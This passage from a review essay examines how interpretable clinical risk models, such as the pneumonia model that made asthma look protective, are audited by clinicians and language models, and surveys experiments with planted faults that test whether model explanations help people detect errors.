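Splines were almost as accurate as the standard EBM on the real outcomes but did far worse at recovering the known curves. A good AUC is therefore weak evidence that a model's graphs are right. Smoothness matters less for asthma, because a yes-or-no input has no curve to smooth. A sparse model is the greater danger for such an input. However, Lengerich and colleagues report that the protective effects of asthma, lung disease and chest pain persist across different kinds of model, so the asthma term is unlikely to be a quirk of one fitting method.

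### Treatment thresholds in the curves

The shape of the risk curve for a numerical input can provide clues about treatment. Doctors often start or intensify a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. If the treatment works, patients just above the threshold may do better than those just below it. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight combinations of treatment benefit and medical practice. In these simulations, a badly placed threshold could produce a sudden jump in the risk curve if doctors followed it strictly, or a hump if they followed it loosely.

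The first account of this work was a preprint, *Death by Round Numbers* (2022), and its revised version added an automatic search for jumps and humps. In the 2025 paper, the search tests whether a suspected jump fits the patients' outcomes better than a straight line drawn across it. It identifies humps by looking for a point where a rising curve begins to fall. It ignores valleys because they usually mark a healthy range with higher risk on either side.

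In the Pittsburgh data, the risk of death jumps when systolic blood pressure falls below 80, but drops when creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, rises above 5 mg/dL. Lengerich and colleagues also applied the method to three versions of MIMIC, a database of intensive care at one Boston hospital, with 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays. As expected, the risk of death rises when blood sodium exceeds the healthy range of 135 to 145 mEq/L. But in all three versions the risk begins to fall at 150, and patients above 155 have a lower risk than patients at 145. A model with this curve could direct treatment away from the patients who need it most.

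The latest version of MIMIC also records treatments, so the researchers could check their explanation. Patients with sodium above the threshold were more likely to receive water and electrolytes. Risk was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose steeply at 3 and 6 mg/dL.

The sodium result fits the treatment explanation well. The creatinine result is less clear, because dialysis use first rises where the risk is highest, not where it falls. Many people with long-standing kidney failure also live with very high creatinine, and they may be in less immediate danger than people whose kidneys have just begun to fail. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some jumps may come from sparse data and that only prospective studies could establish the cause.

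In the MIMIC-II data, tree-based models fitted by Chang and colleagues showed dips in the risk of death near systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. The researchers attribute these dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively above those values. Splines and FLAM did not show the dips. But when the researchers generated artificial outcomes from a smooth blood pressure curve, the tree-based models still showed a drop at 175 and an abrupt jump at 225, neither of which was in the true curve. The fitting method may therefore have produced at least part of the pattern in the real data.

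A sharp drop in risk may also be unrelated to treatment. The same data include a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen to the blood, and the risk of death drops suddenly at a value of 332. Hospitals often did not take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332.

### Why the pattern exists

Some critics argue that an attribution can describe a model perfectly without explaining why a pattern exists, and this is true for asthma. If better care in one group of hospitals and the admission of milder cases in another produced identical records, the same training procedure would yield the same model from each, with the same asthma term and SHAP values. No method that uses only the model and its inputs can distinguish the two situations.

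The intervention in "interventional SHAP" is on the numbers fed to the model, though the name may suggest an intervention on the patient. Changing asthma from 1 to 0 shows how the prediction would change, but not what would happen to a patient who had no asthma, or to one who had asthma and went home. *Stop comparing spells* similarly argues that an engineer can trace every step of the calculation in a neural network that warns of sepsis and still not know whether the network has detected early signs of illness or a confounder in its training data.

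The critics' claim is slightly too strong for numerical inputs. There is no obvious biological reason for the danger of high sodium to start falling at exactly 150, so a turn at that value makes a treatment threshold more likely. But this inference depends on knowing where doctors set their thresholds, and a reader could easily guess wrong, as the value of 332 shows. The asthma graph provides even less evidence, since it has only one step and no position along a scale to compare with medical practice. Lengerich and colleagues could check their sodium explanation against treatment records, but the same check isn't possible for asthma with the 46 Pittsburgh inputs, which include no record of the treatment that followed.

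## What clinicians and language models flag when they review real models

A shape function exposes a misleading factor only if someone looks at the function and objects. Researchers have asked clinicians, and more recently language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), to review models trained on real patient records. Nobody had planted errors in the models described here, so the total number of errors was unknown.

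### Ranking risk without seeing who died

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, used disagreement between clinicians and data as a search tool. They trained boosted trees to predict death in hospital, using 24,508 patients from MIMIC-II, the Boston intensive care database, and 17 inputs that common severity scores use. They then turned the paths through the trees into rules and fitted a logistic regression that kept the 126 most useful rules. Each rule picks out a subgroup of patients by combining several conditions, such as an age above 75, very low blood pressure and a low coma score.

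Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco then judged the subgroups. For each rule, a screen showed the subgroup's typical values, with those of all patients underneath. The clinician chose one of five answers, from a much lower to a much higher risk of death than average, without seeing how many patients in the subgroup had died. The task took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds per rule.

The researchers ranked the rules once by the clinicians' average answer and once by the actual death rate. The two rankings broadly agreed. The researchers then examined the 5% of rules with the largest disagreement in each direction, 12 rules in all, whose two ranks differed by at least 37 places.

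| What the rules describe | Rules | Clinicians' estimate, compared with the data | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low coma score, fast heart rate | 1 | Higher | Error in coding the coma score |
| Low coma score, slower heart rate | 3 | Higher | None |
| Age above about 74, otherwise fairly well | 2 | Higher | Clinicians overestimated the danger of age |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | 4 | Lower | Clinicians underestimated these findings |
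| High oxygen ratio | 2 | Lower | Hidden effect of being on a ventilator |

Gennatas and colleagues attribute half of the 12 disagreements to the clinicians. Their method shows where clinicians' expectations differ from death rates, but not which of the two is misleading. For the older patients, the data may be more misleading than the researchers assume. If doctors admit people over 80 to intensive care only when their general health is good, the low death rate partly reflects that choice.

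The method also flags about 12 rules for investigation however good the model is, because some rules always have the largest disagreements. The number of flagged rules therefore doesn't indicate how many faults the model has.

### Low coma scores without a coma

The Glasgow Coma Scale scores how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves, from 3 for no response to 15 for normal. Staff cannot assess it properly in an intubated patient, who has a breathing tube in the windpipe. MIMIC-II gave these patients the lowest possible score. When the clinicians rated a subgroup with very low scores as far more dangerous than the data suggested, the researchers contacted the database's maintainers, who confirmed the coding. Intubation was not among the 17 inputs, so the team reconstructed it from a later version of the database:

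| Patients | Number | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Coma score below 8, not intubated | 1,236 | 28% |
| Intubated | 6,493 | 19% |

Treatment and coding both contribute to the error. Doctors intubate people for many reasons, including surgery, and many of these patients have no brain injury. The database recorded the treatment as if it were a sign of deep coma. If all the intubated patients had the lowest score, they made up 84% of the two groups combined, whose death rate was about 20%. A model that relied on the score alone would predict a risk of about 20% for everyone in both groups, understating the risk of death for a comatose patient without a tube by about 8 percentage points.

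In the accepted account of the asthma rule, extra care prevented deaths and so made a dangerous condition look safe. Here the lowest coma score would look too safe even if ventilators saved nobody, because most patients with that score may not have been in a coma. Ventilators do save lives, so both mechanisms may be at work, and the two death rates are not enough to tell their effects apart.

Missing values of the oxygen ratio, a lung measurement, caused the misleading drop in risk at 332. A related problem is that doctors mostly measured the ratio in patients on ventilators. When the ratio was above 337, 13% of intubated patients died, compared with 4.6% of the others. Clinicians took a high ratio to mean healthy lungs, while the model used the ratio as a proxy for intubation. Gennatas and colleagues credit Caruana and his co-worker Sarah Tan with pointing out the effect of the missing values,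 so this discovery did not come from the clinicians' ratings alone.

The oxygen ratio was also the most important input, both in a random forest trained on the data and in the clinicians' answers. A reviewer who only checked whether the model relied on sensible inputs would have approved it. Although intubation was left out of the data, the researchers could predict it from the other inputs with 97% accuracy, so the model still had access to that information.

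To test whether disagreement was a useful warning, the team removed the rules that the clinicians disputed most. This lowered the AUC on other patients from MIMIC-II but raised it on a recoded version of those patients' records and on new patients from 2008 to 2012. When only the 53 least disputed rules remained, performance fell again. On average, the disputed rules generalized poorly to changed data. The test is stronger evidence about coding errors than about treatment, because all the patients came from one hospital, where habits of care may have changed little.

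### Reading a graph and judging it

Unlike the clinicians in San Francisco, the doctors in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) saw the model's graphs of risk. The researchers trained a GA2M to predict death in intensive care and selected eight of its graphs, four curves for single inputs and four maps for pairs of inputs. They judged that half of the eight fitted medical knowledge and half contradicted it.

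Twelve doctors at University Hospital Münster in Germany watched a ten-minute introduction and then judged whether 30 statements about the graphs were true, for example that a breathing rate of 35 carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They were right 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They typically rated themselves "certain" that they understood each graph.

The doctors also had to say whether they would keep each graph in a model for real use. They disagreed about which graphs contradicted medical knowledge and which to exclude. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected this, because the question leaves much room for interpretation. The disagreement is still a problem for auditing models this way, because an audit depends on deciding which graphs to keep, and that is harder than reading them correctly.

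### Eighty-five graphs in four hours

The Münster group later reviewed a whole model. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues trained an EBM on records of 15,589 intensive care stays to predict which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving. They limited the model to 85 graphs, 80 for single inputs and five for pairs, so that people could read all of it.

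The reviewers were a senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician responsible for the department's data, and the model's developer. They agreed on four kinds of problem in advance and spent about three minutes on each graph. A graph could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Graphs flagged | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |
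| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Cannot be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

The team flagged 33 graphs, removed 18 and kept 15 despite their problems, including seven of the 13 that contradicted medical knowledge. The reviewers removed a graph only if its problem was clear and affected many patients. They found it hard to decide which graphs to remove because most looked at least slightly wrong somewhere.

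The team's best find was that the hospital had changed how it measured a blood-clotting test, which they could see from the distribution of the test's values. The five graphs based on the test therefore no longer applied to new patients. The team also removed a curve for hematocrit, the share of red cells in the blood, because it showed raised risk between about 25% and 28.5% but reduced risk just below and just above that range. They removed all five maps for pairs of variables because they found them uninterpretable, although these were the five most important terms in the model.

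Hegselmann and colleagues report that the review improved the model's performance on held-out patients. But nearly all of the AUC improvement seems to come from removing the five maps. The model had an AUC of 0.681 with its 80 single-input graphs, 0.646 once the maps were added, and 0.680 after the review. Removing the other 13 graphs made almost no difference to the AUC. Those graphs could still be harmful, because a misleading pattern can improve predictions for test patients from the same hospital.

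The reviewers noticed that they tended to invent explanations for graphs without clear evidence. They were also more inclined to trust that the program had found something real when a graph was hard to understand. The researchers expect that another team would have made different choices.

### GPT-4 reads the pneumonia model

A language model can review graphs without fatigue, and its training data includes a great deal of medical writing. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, to review an EBM trained on the Pittsburgh pneumonia records. The full model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so the researchers' software converted each graph into a list of ranges and values, prompted GPT-4 to summarize each list, and then prompted it to rank the surprises overall.

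GPT-4 flagged the drop in risk when creatinine exceeds 5 mg/dL. It suggested that there might be too few such patients for a reliable estimate, or that they might receive more aggressive care. It also suggested that aggressive treatment made very low blood sodium look less dangerous than expected. These explanations are sensible, and the Pittsburgh doctors thought of a similar treatment explanation for asthma.

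Other answers were worse. GPT-4 flagged the fall in risk with rising blood pressure as surprising, on the grounds that high blood pressure is unhealthy. Low blood pressure is the well-known danger in acute pneumonia, so GPT-4 had flagged a correct graph. It also put the average risk of death for an 82-year-old at 57%, because it converted the age term of +0.29 directly into a probability and left out the model's baseline. Adding the term to the average score of about −2.2 gives a risk of about 13%. Lengerich and colleagues missed the error and describe the 57% as correct.

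The paper is an early demonstration and does not measure how many of GPT-4's flags were right or how many problems it missed. Its printed lists of surprises do not include asthma, chest pain or chronic lung disease. The longest list has 13 inputs, all of them numerical.

### Reasoning or recall

If a language model had flagged asthma in this model, that would have been weak evidence that it had read the graph. The pneumonia records are not public, but papers and talks have described the asthma finding since 2015, and any language model trained on that literature could repeat it without looking at the graph. Lengerich and colleagues raise this concern. When they asked GPT-3.5 for surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it any model, it made up five, including a lower death rate among current smokers. GPT-4 replied to the same request that it had no graphs to interpret.

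The creatinine flag is harder to explain as recall of training data. *Death by Round Numbers*, the preprint that first described such treatment thresholds, appeared several months after September 2021, the training cutoff given in GPT-4's output. A model's output about its own cutoff is weak evidence, though, and the general idea that hospitals treat the sickest patients more aggressively was already in print.

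Removing the inputs' familiar names is one way to rule out recall. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks on simulated patients and gave ten of the inputs neutral labels, so medical knowledge could not help with them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given a tool for running calculations, could still work out how the networks used these inputs, so a language model can find out what a model computes without having read about it.

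But neutral names also make it impossible to judge whether an effect is medically plausible, because a reviewer can't apply general medical knowledge to an unnamed laboratory value. Reviewers need that knowledge, and the concern is only that a language model may recall the answer to the particular case. A better test would show a language model an altered pneumonia model in which asthma raises the risk, and check whether the language model describes that graph or repeats the well-known result in which asthma appears to lower the risk. None of the studies here includes such a test.

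### Surprises in the stroke models

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries alone* (Liu and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring how useful a language model's flags are. Liu and Yang trained eight models on patients from the International Stroke Trial, using four methods to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency. GPT-6 Astra reviewed each model three times. It could not see inside the models, so it made up patients and studied the models' predictions for them. It also reviewed copies with planted faults and found most of the faults, but its reports on the eight unaltered models are more relevant here.

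Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 reviews of unaltered models, and the average was 17 problems per review. A program then checked each report against the model's predictions. It confirmed the first problem on the list in 6 reviews, and in 11 it could not find that problem in the model at all.

Across the whole study, including the copies, Astra reported 22.5 problems per review for EBMs and 1.5 for logistic regressions. Much of this difference comes from the shape of the models' curves, because most reports concerned sudden steps in risk and an EBM's curves consist of steps. Comparing the two kinds of model by counting flags would therefore exaggerate how many more faults EBMs have.

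Liu and Yang also asked for relationships that a doctor would not expect, and tested them on patients who joined the trial later. After they merged repeated answers and set aside known risk factors, 601 relationships were left.

| Source of the relationships | Number | Held in later patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% |
| Simple statistical scan of the training data | 101 | 28% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% |

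The scan had an advantage because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the researchers discarded everything that failed the same test on the training data, the two sources performed about equally well, at 33% for Astra and 30% for the scan. The test can also miss real but weak effects. Even so, most of the unexpected patterns that Astra reported were probably noise that the models picked up.

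Checking a surprising finding against data from later patients filters out chance results. It does not filter out risk factors that look protective because of treatment, such as asthma, since the later patients would receive the same kind of care.

### What surprise leaves out

All these reviewers worked largely by comparing the model with what they believed about medicine and flagging the differences. This produces false leads when those beliefs are wrong or incomplete. For example, the clinicians in San Francisco underrated the risk from high blood urea, although other research had linked it to death. The asthma effect might also be partly biological, as Zein and Erzurum propose.

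Missed faults are harder to count. When extra care makes a risk factor look less dangerous but not protective, as in one version of the earlier invented example, reviewers see nothing surprising in the graph. The ranking method of Gennatas and colleagues could in principle catch such a case, because clinicians estimate the size of a risk as well as its direction. But Gennatas and colleagues examined only the most extreme disagreements, and the disagreement over an understated risk could easily be too small to be included.

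The method also depends on where clinicians get their expectations. A doctor who reasons from physiology will rate asthma with pneumonia as dangerous, which contradicts the model's prediction. But one who remembers how such patients fared in hospital may rate it as fairly safe, because those patients received the same extra care as the ones in the records. Nobody would then investigate, because the doctor's rating would match the prediction.

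The reviewers of the Münster model may have accepted one pattern too readily. The model's most important single-input graph plots risk against the time since a patient last had a breathing tube. Risk is high for patients who had one immediately before leaving intensive care, which makes sense. But patients whose tube came out between about ten hours and four days before they left have a lower risk than those with no tube on record. The earlier tube does not itself protect them. Many of these patients may have been recovering from planned surgery, or staff may have watched them more closely. The reviewers kept the graph, and the accuracy figures cannot show whether they were right.

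## Controlled tests of whether explanations help people find faults

Experimenters can measure how often reviewers catch a fault by deliberately putting an error, called a *planted fault*, into a model or its data. They then count how many people notice it or measure how much it harms people's decisions. Researchers have done this with biased diagnoses, corrupted census data, overpriced flats and misleading photographs. None of these experiments used a risk factor that looks protective because of treatment, so they are only analogies for the asthma rule, and some are much closer than others.

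### Doctors with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested how hospital clinicians respond to bad advice from a diagnostic model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part. Each read nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD.

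The clinicians judged the first two cases without advice and got 73% of these judgements right, The Hospitalist reports. The next six cases came with a model's predictions, some from a standard model and some from a systematically biased one. The clinicians were randomly assigned to see either the predictions alone (231 clinicians) or the predictions with explanations based on the images (226 clinicians).

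Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with the standard model and its explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased model. Both changes were statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not make up for the loss, so these clinicians would have done better with no model than with the biased one.

The clinicians had the X-rays and laboratory results and could have overruled the model. A doctor who sees a low predicted risk for an asthmatic patient would also know enough to reject the prediction, but might not do so. However, an image-based explanation marks part of an X-ray and leaves the clinician to work out how that part affected the prediction. A chart for the pneumonia model can show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, which a doctor can dispute directly.

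The experiment also measured diagnoses, which are only an indirect sign of whether anyone noticed the bias, since a clinician may distrust a prediction and still be swayed by it. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that much work remains to develop better explanation tools. People who already have a prediction may also pay little attention to how the model reached it. Heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the further gain from heat maps could be due to chance.

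*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* planted faults in the explanations themselves, by shuffling the reasons given for a model's insulin doses in ten cases without telling the clinicians. This tests whether clinicians believe a false explanation of a model. The asthma problem is the reverse, because the explanation is accurate but the model is unsafe to follow.

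### A spike at age 38

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) set a task closer to an auditor's work. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model trained on 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Six participants got an additive model with its graphs, and five got boosted trees with SHAP charts. Both sets of displays covered the whole model as well as individual predictions.

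The researchers had planted four problems in the data. They asked a question about each affected input, such as how age relates to income, and counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing as a success.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
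| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Included education as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Grouped weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |

Together the 11 participants noticed 11 of a possible 44 problems. They did much better on two questions that called for general judgement. Ten answered well when asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model.

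With so few participants, the rates are very uncertain. For the spike at age 38, the true rate among similar data scientists could be from 11% to 69%. The questions also made the problems easier to find by pointing to the input involved, a hint that someone reading the 56 graphs and maps of the pneumonia model doesn't get.

Some participants noticed a problem and explained it away. One wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The reviewers in Münster noticed that they did the same with their intensive care graphs. Kaur's participants rated their confidence that they understood the displays at 5.6 out of 7 on average, so low confidence did not alert them to what they had missed.

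The spike is also realistic, since filled-in averages caused the false drop in risk at an oxygen ratio of 332 in the Boston intensive care data too. Caruana helped identify that drop and co-authored this study, so it is hard to dismiss the low detection rates as the work of people hostile to additive models.

### Noticing a fault and rejecting the model

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw displays in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

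People shown the additive model's graphs answered factual questions about their display more accurately and with less mental effort than people shown SHAP charts. They were also more sceptical of the model when the display was sabotaged. These results favour additive models, although the two groups saw different models as well as different displays.

Sabotage made participants less confident that the model was reasonable, but it did not change how ready they thought the model was for use. Overall, 18% gave it a low rating for readiness, 14% were neutral, and about two thirds rated it ready for use. Few participants in any group voiced a suspicion about the data or the model, and sabotage made no clear difference to how many did. One participant with intact SHAP charts praised the model for linking widowhood to higher income, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit.

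An experiment with photographs found a similar gap between participants' doubts and their decisions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal recognition software. The participants saw dog photographs, the model's predictions and heat maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

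One of the models had learned to rely on the background. The median ratings for this model were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of heat map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model. With each kind, most participants said the heat map did not highlight the part of the image they had expected, but some people still recommended the model, and the group as a whole did not firmly reject it.

Participants were harsher on a model that the researchers had trained with some wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They mostly based these ratings on the model's predictions, which they could see were wrong, and made little use of the heat maps.

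The pneumonia model's predictions for asthmatic patients match the recorded outcomes, so people comparing the two would see no mistake. If people mainly reject models that make visible mistakes, they will tend to accept a model like this one, which is dangerous because of how a hospital would use it.

### Visible weights as a distraction

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 members of the public recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats with the help of a linear regression model. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Any difference between these groups must therefore come from seeing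 the weights.

The model did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than those who could not (p = 0.003). The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same result.

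The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat's odd layout. They tested this in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, by showing some a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. As before, seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the price when there was no message. People who saw the message corrected the price more, and for them the weights no longer made a significant difference.

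In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any advice, and again seeing the weights did no measurable harm. This supports the method that Gennatas and colleagues used in San Francisco, where clinicians judged the risk of each subgroup without seeing its death rate. People who estimate first have something to compare with the model. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not randomize the order, so the evidence is only suggestive.

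The weight on bathrooms is a coefficient like the weight on asthma in a logistic regression, so participants saw a display much like the one an auditor of such a model would read. The task was less like an audit, because participants were paid between $1.00 and $2.50 and had no reason to study the model. The fault also differed. The model priced ordinary flats reasonably and went wrong only on rare ones, whereas the asthma term affects every asthmatic patient.

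The way the researchers designed the test is the most useful evidence for auditors. They read the model's weights, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and made up a flat to expose the weakness. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. The weights that distracted people pricing a flat therefore helped the researchers find a flaw. This is one team's experience with a very small model, but it fits the Pittsburgh case, in which the people who questioned the asthma rule were developing the model and had no patient waiting for a decision.

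### Readers who know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a warning more directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and told a randomly selected group in advance that the model might rely on a misleading signal in the images. The participants then rated models that recognise dog breeds, again from 1 to 5, with one of three kinds of explanation or none.

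The first kind was a heat map. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes. The third lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
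| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No unwarned group clearly rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations helps people who do not know what to look for. The ratings do show a slight benefit, since unwarned people gave the faulty model a 3 with any of the explanations and a 4 without one. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily go ahead with a model that its reviewers rated as neither good nor bad.

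The warning did not change the median ratings among people with heat maps. Among people with TCAV, the medians for both models were a point lower with the warning, so people were more suspicious but no better at telling the two models apart. Only the people who had both the warning and TCAV rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale. A drawback of TCAV is that it can test for a concept, such as stripes, only after somebody has named it.

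The same researchers also tested the explanations without human readers, using X-rays of children's hands and a model that estimates bone age. They added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to rely on the tag. They then compared four kinds of heat map with an ideal one that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average scores were between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty model and between 0.46 and 0.61 for a sound model that ignored the tag. A heat map of a tagged image can therefore wrongly suggest that a sound model relies on the tag. When the misleading signal was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even if the researchers knew what to look for.

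On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave heat maps for the faulty model that only weakly resembled those for the sound one. That difference could reveal a problem if a reviewer had a sound copy to compare with, but in practice a reviewer has only the one model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation can reveal a fault that nobody has named in advance. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective. A good score would mean that the explanation contains the necessary information, but not necessarily that a person would notice it.

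Reviewers also need to look at the right patients. If 10% of pneumonia patients have asthma and a reviewer checks the individual explanations for ten patients chosen at random, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten has asthma. In the earlier invented model, each explanation would then show the absence of asthma raising the risk by a negligible 0.03. A reviewer who already suspects a problem with how the model treats asthma can look up asthmatic patients and see the effect at once.

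A global display removes this element of luck because it gives asthma its own graph whether or not anyone suspects it. The display has to show these graphs, and a ranking of inputs by the average size of their attributions is not enough. Common tools offer such rankings, which *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls "makeshift". Kaur's participants had global displays with a graph for each input and still missed most of the problems, so a good display makes a fault visible but does not ensure that anyone recognises it.

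### Faults that clash with medical knowledge

The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors believed. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on contradictions of this kind, with clinicians and patient records. The team trained models to predict whether men would be alive ten years after surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer, using data on 85,432 patients, of whom 74.9% survived that long.

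Doctors expect a man's chances of survival to fall or stay the same as the stage of his cancer increases, if nothing else changes. A neural network and a set of boosted trees trained on the same data both made predictions that contradicted this expectation, but in different ways. The researchers therefore surveyed clinicians about which inputs should move survival in only one direction, then trained a second set of boosted trees constrained to match their answers.

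They then showed clinicians how the constrained and unconstrained models had reached their predictions for individual patients, and asked which model they preferred. Clinicians saw the difference more clearly when the two models differed more in how they made a prediction. This is more reassuring about large contradictions than about small ones, such as the modest asthma step in the pneumonia model.

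The experiment was also easier than an audit in one way, because the clinicians could compare two models side by side. Vallon and colleagues defined a fault as a departure from what clinicians expect, so their method cannot count faults that agree with those expectations. For example, a rule that asthma must not look protective would not catch a model that merely understates the danger of asthma.

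None of these experiments directly compares a fault that contradicts medical knowledge with one that fits it. The closest comparison is between two of the problems Kaur planted. Four people noticed the spike at 38, which looks strange on a graph, and only one noticed the three labels for federal employees, each of which looks reasonable. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is only three people.

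### Heat maps, lay readers and shape functions

A defender of readable models could reply that most of these experiments tested a different task. Reviewers of an additive model read exact graphs of named medical inputs, with time to think and colleagues to consult, whereas participants in these experiments interpreted coloured patches on photographs or were paid a dollar to estimate the prices of flats.

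Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend beyond images. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that results might differ for domain experts, data scientists or medical tasks. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns more generally that results from such evaluations might not carry over to real use.

There is also a technical reason to treat shape functions separately. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses SHAP to understand a model of heart disease. The doctor plots the attributions for age over many patients and sees them rise steadily. For some models, it would be wrong to conclude from this that an older patient would get a higher predicted risk, even if the plot looks smooth and stable. A heat map or SHAP plot can mislead a careful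 reader about what a model does in a way that the graphs of an additive model cannot.

This defence works well against the experiments on images. When a heat map marks a tag that the model ignores, the explanation is wrong, but this provides little evidence about graphs that cannot be wrong in that way. The defence is weaker against the experiments with flats because the weights shown there were also exact, although the readers were members of the public with little at stake.

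The defence mostly fails against Kaur's study. The participants were professionals. Six of them had the graphs of an additive model built from boosted trees, like the pneumonia model of 2015, and a question directed them to the right input. Only four of the 11 participants noticed the spike at 38, and the published count combines both kinds of display. Even if all four had the additive model, at least two of the six with exact graphs missed a fault plainly visible on one of those graphs.

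These experiments leave open whether explanations help experts who review a model carefully. In the survey, Kaur and colleagues found that more experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model when its explanations were nonsense. No participant needed medical knowledge, and a lung specialist has much firmer expectations about asthma than a data scientist has about age and income. None of the experiments tested whether a team like the one in Münster, which reviewed a whole model graph by graph, could find a planted fault.

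None of the studies varied how much time participants had. Kaur's survey took 44 minutes on average, a fair amount for four groups of questions, and most participants still approved the model. More time might help reviewers check the data behind a strange graph, but it might also give them longer to think of a reason why the graph makes sense.

The defence does not apply to doctors at the bedside, who see one patient's prediction and perhaps a short list of reasons. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues is still the best guide to how these doctors would respond, even though it used heat maps, because it tested hospital clinicians and measured their decisions. It gives little reason to expect doctors to catch faults that the auditors had missed.

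### The asthma fault itself

None of these experiments with human readers planted a treatment-confounded risk factor, so they did not measure how often people detect this fault. In the stroke-model study, GPT-6 Astra, a language model with a tool for running calculations, found most of the faults planted in clinical prediction models, but its success doesn't indicate how well a doctor would do with a set of graphs. Kaur's 25% is not an estimate for asthma either. The rate could be much higher for a lung specialist, who expects asthma to be dangerous, and much lower for a factor whose danger the model understates rather than reverses.

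Researchers could use existing methods to test whether reviewers notice when treatment has hidden a condition's danger. They could simulate patients with and without a dangerous condition, then fit the same kind of additive model to three versions of the data. In the first, patients with the condition would receive extra care effective enough to make it look protective. In the second, the extra care would hide only part of the danger. In the third, all patients would receive the same care, so the graph would be right and any objection to it would be a false alarm. Each reviewer would see one version, chosen at random. The condition should not be asthma, because many reviewers will already know that case.

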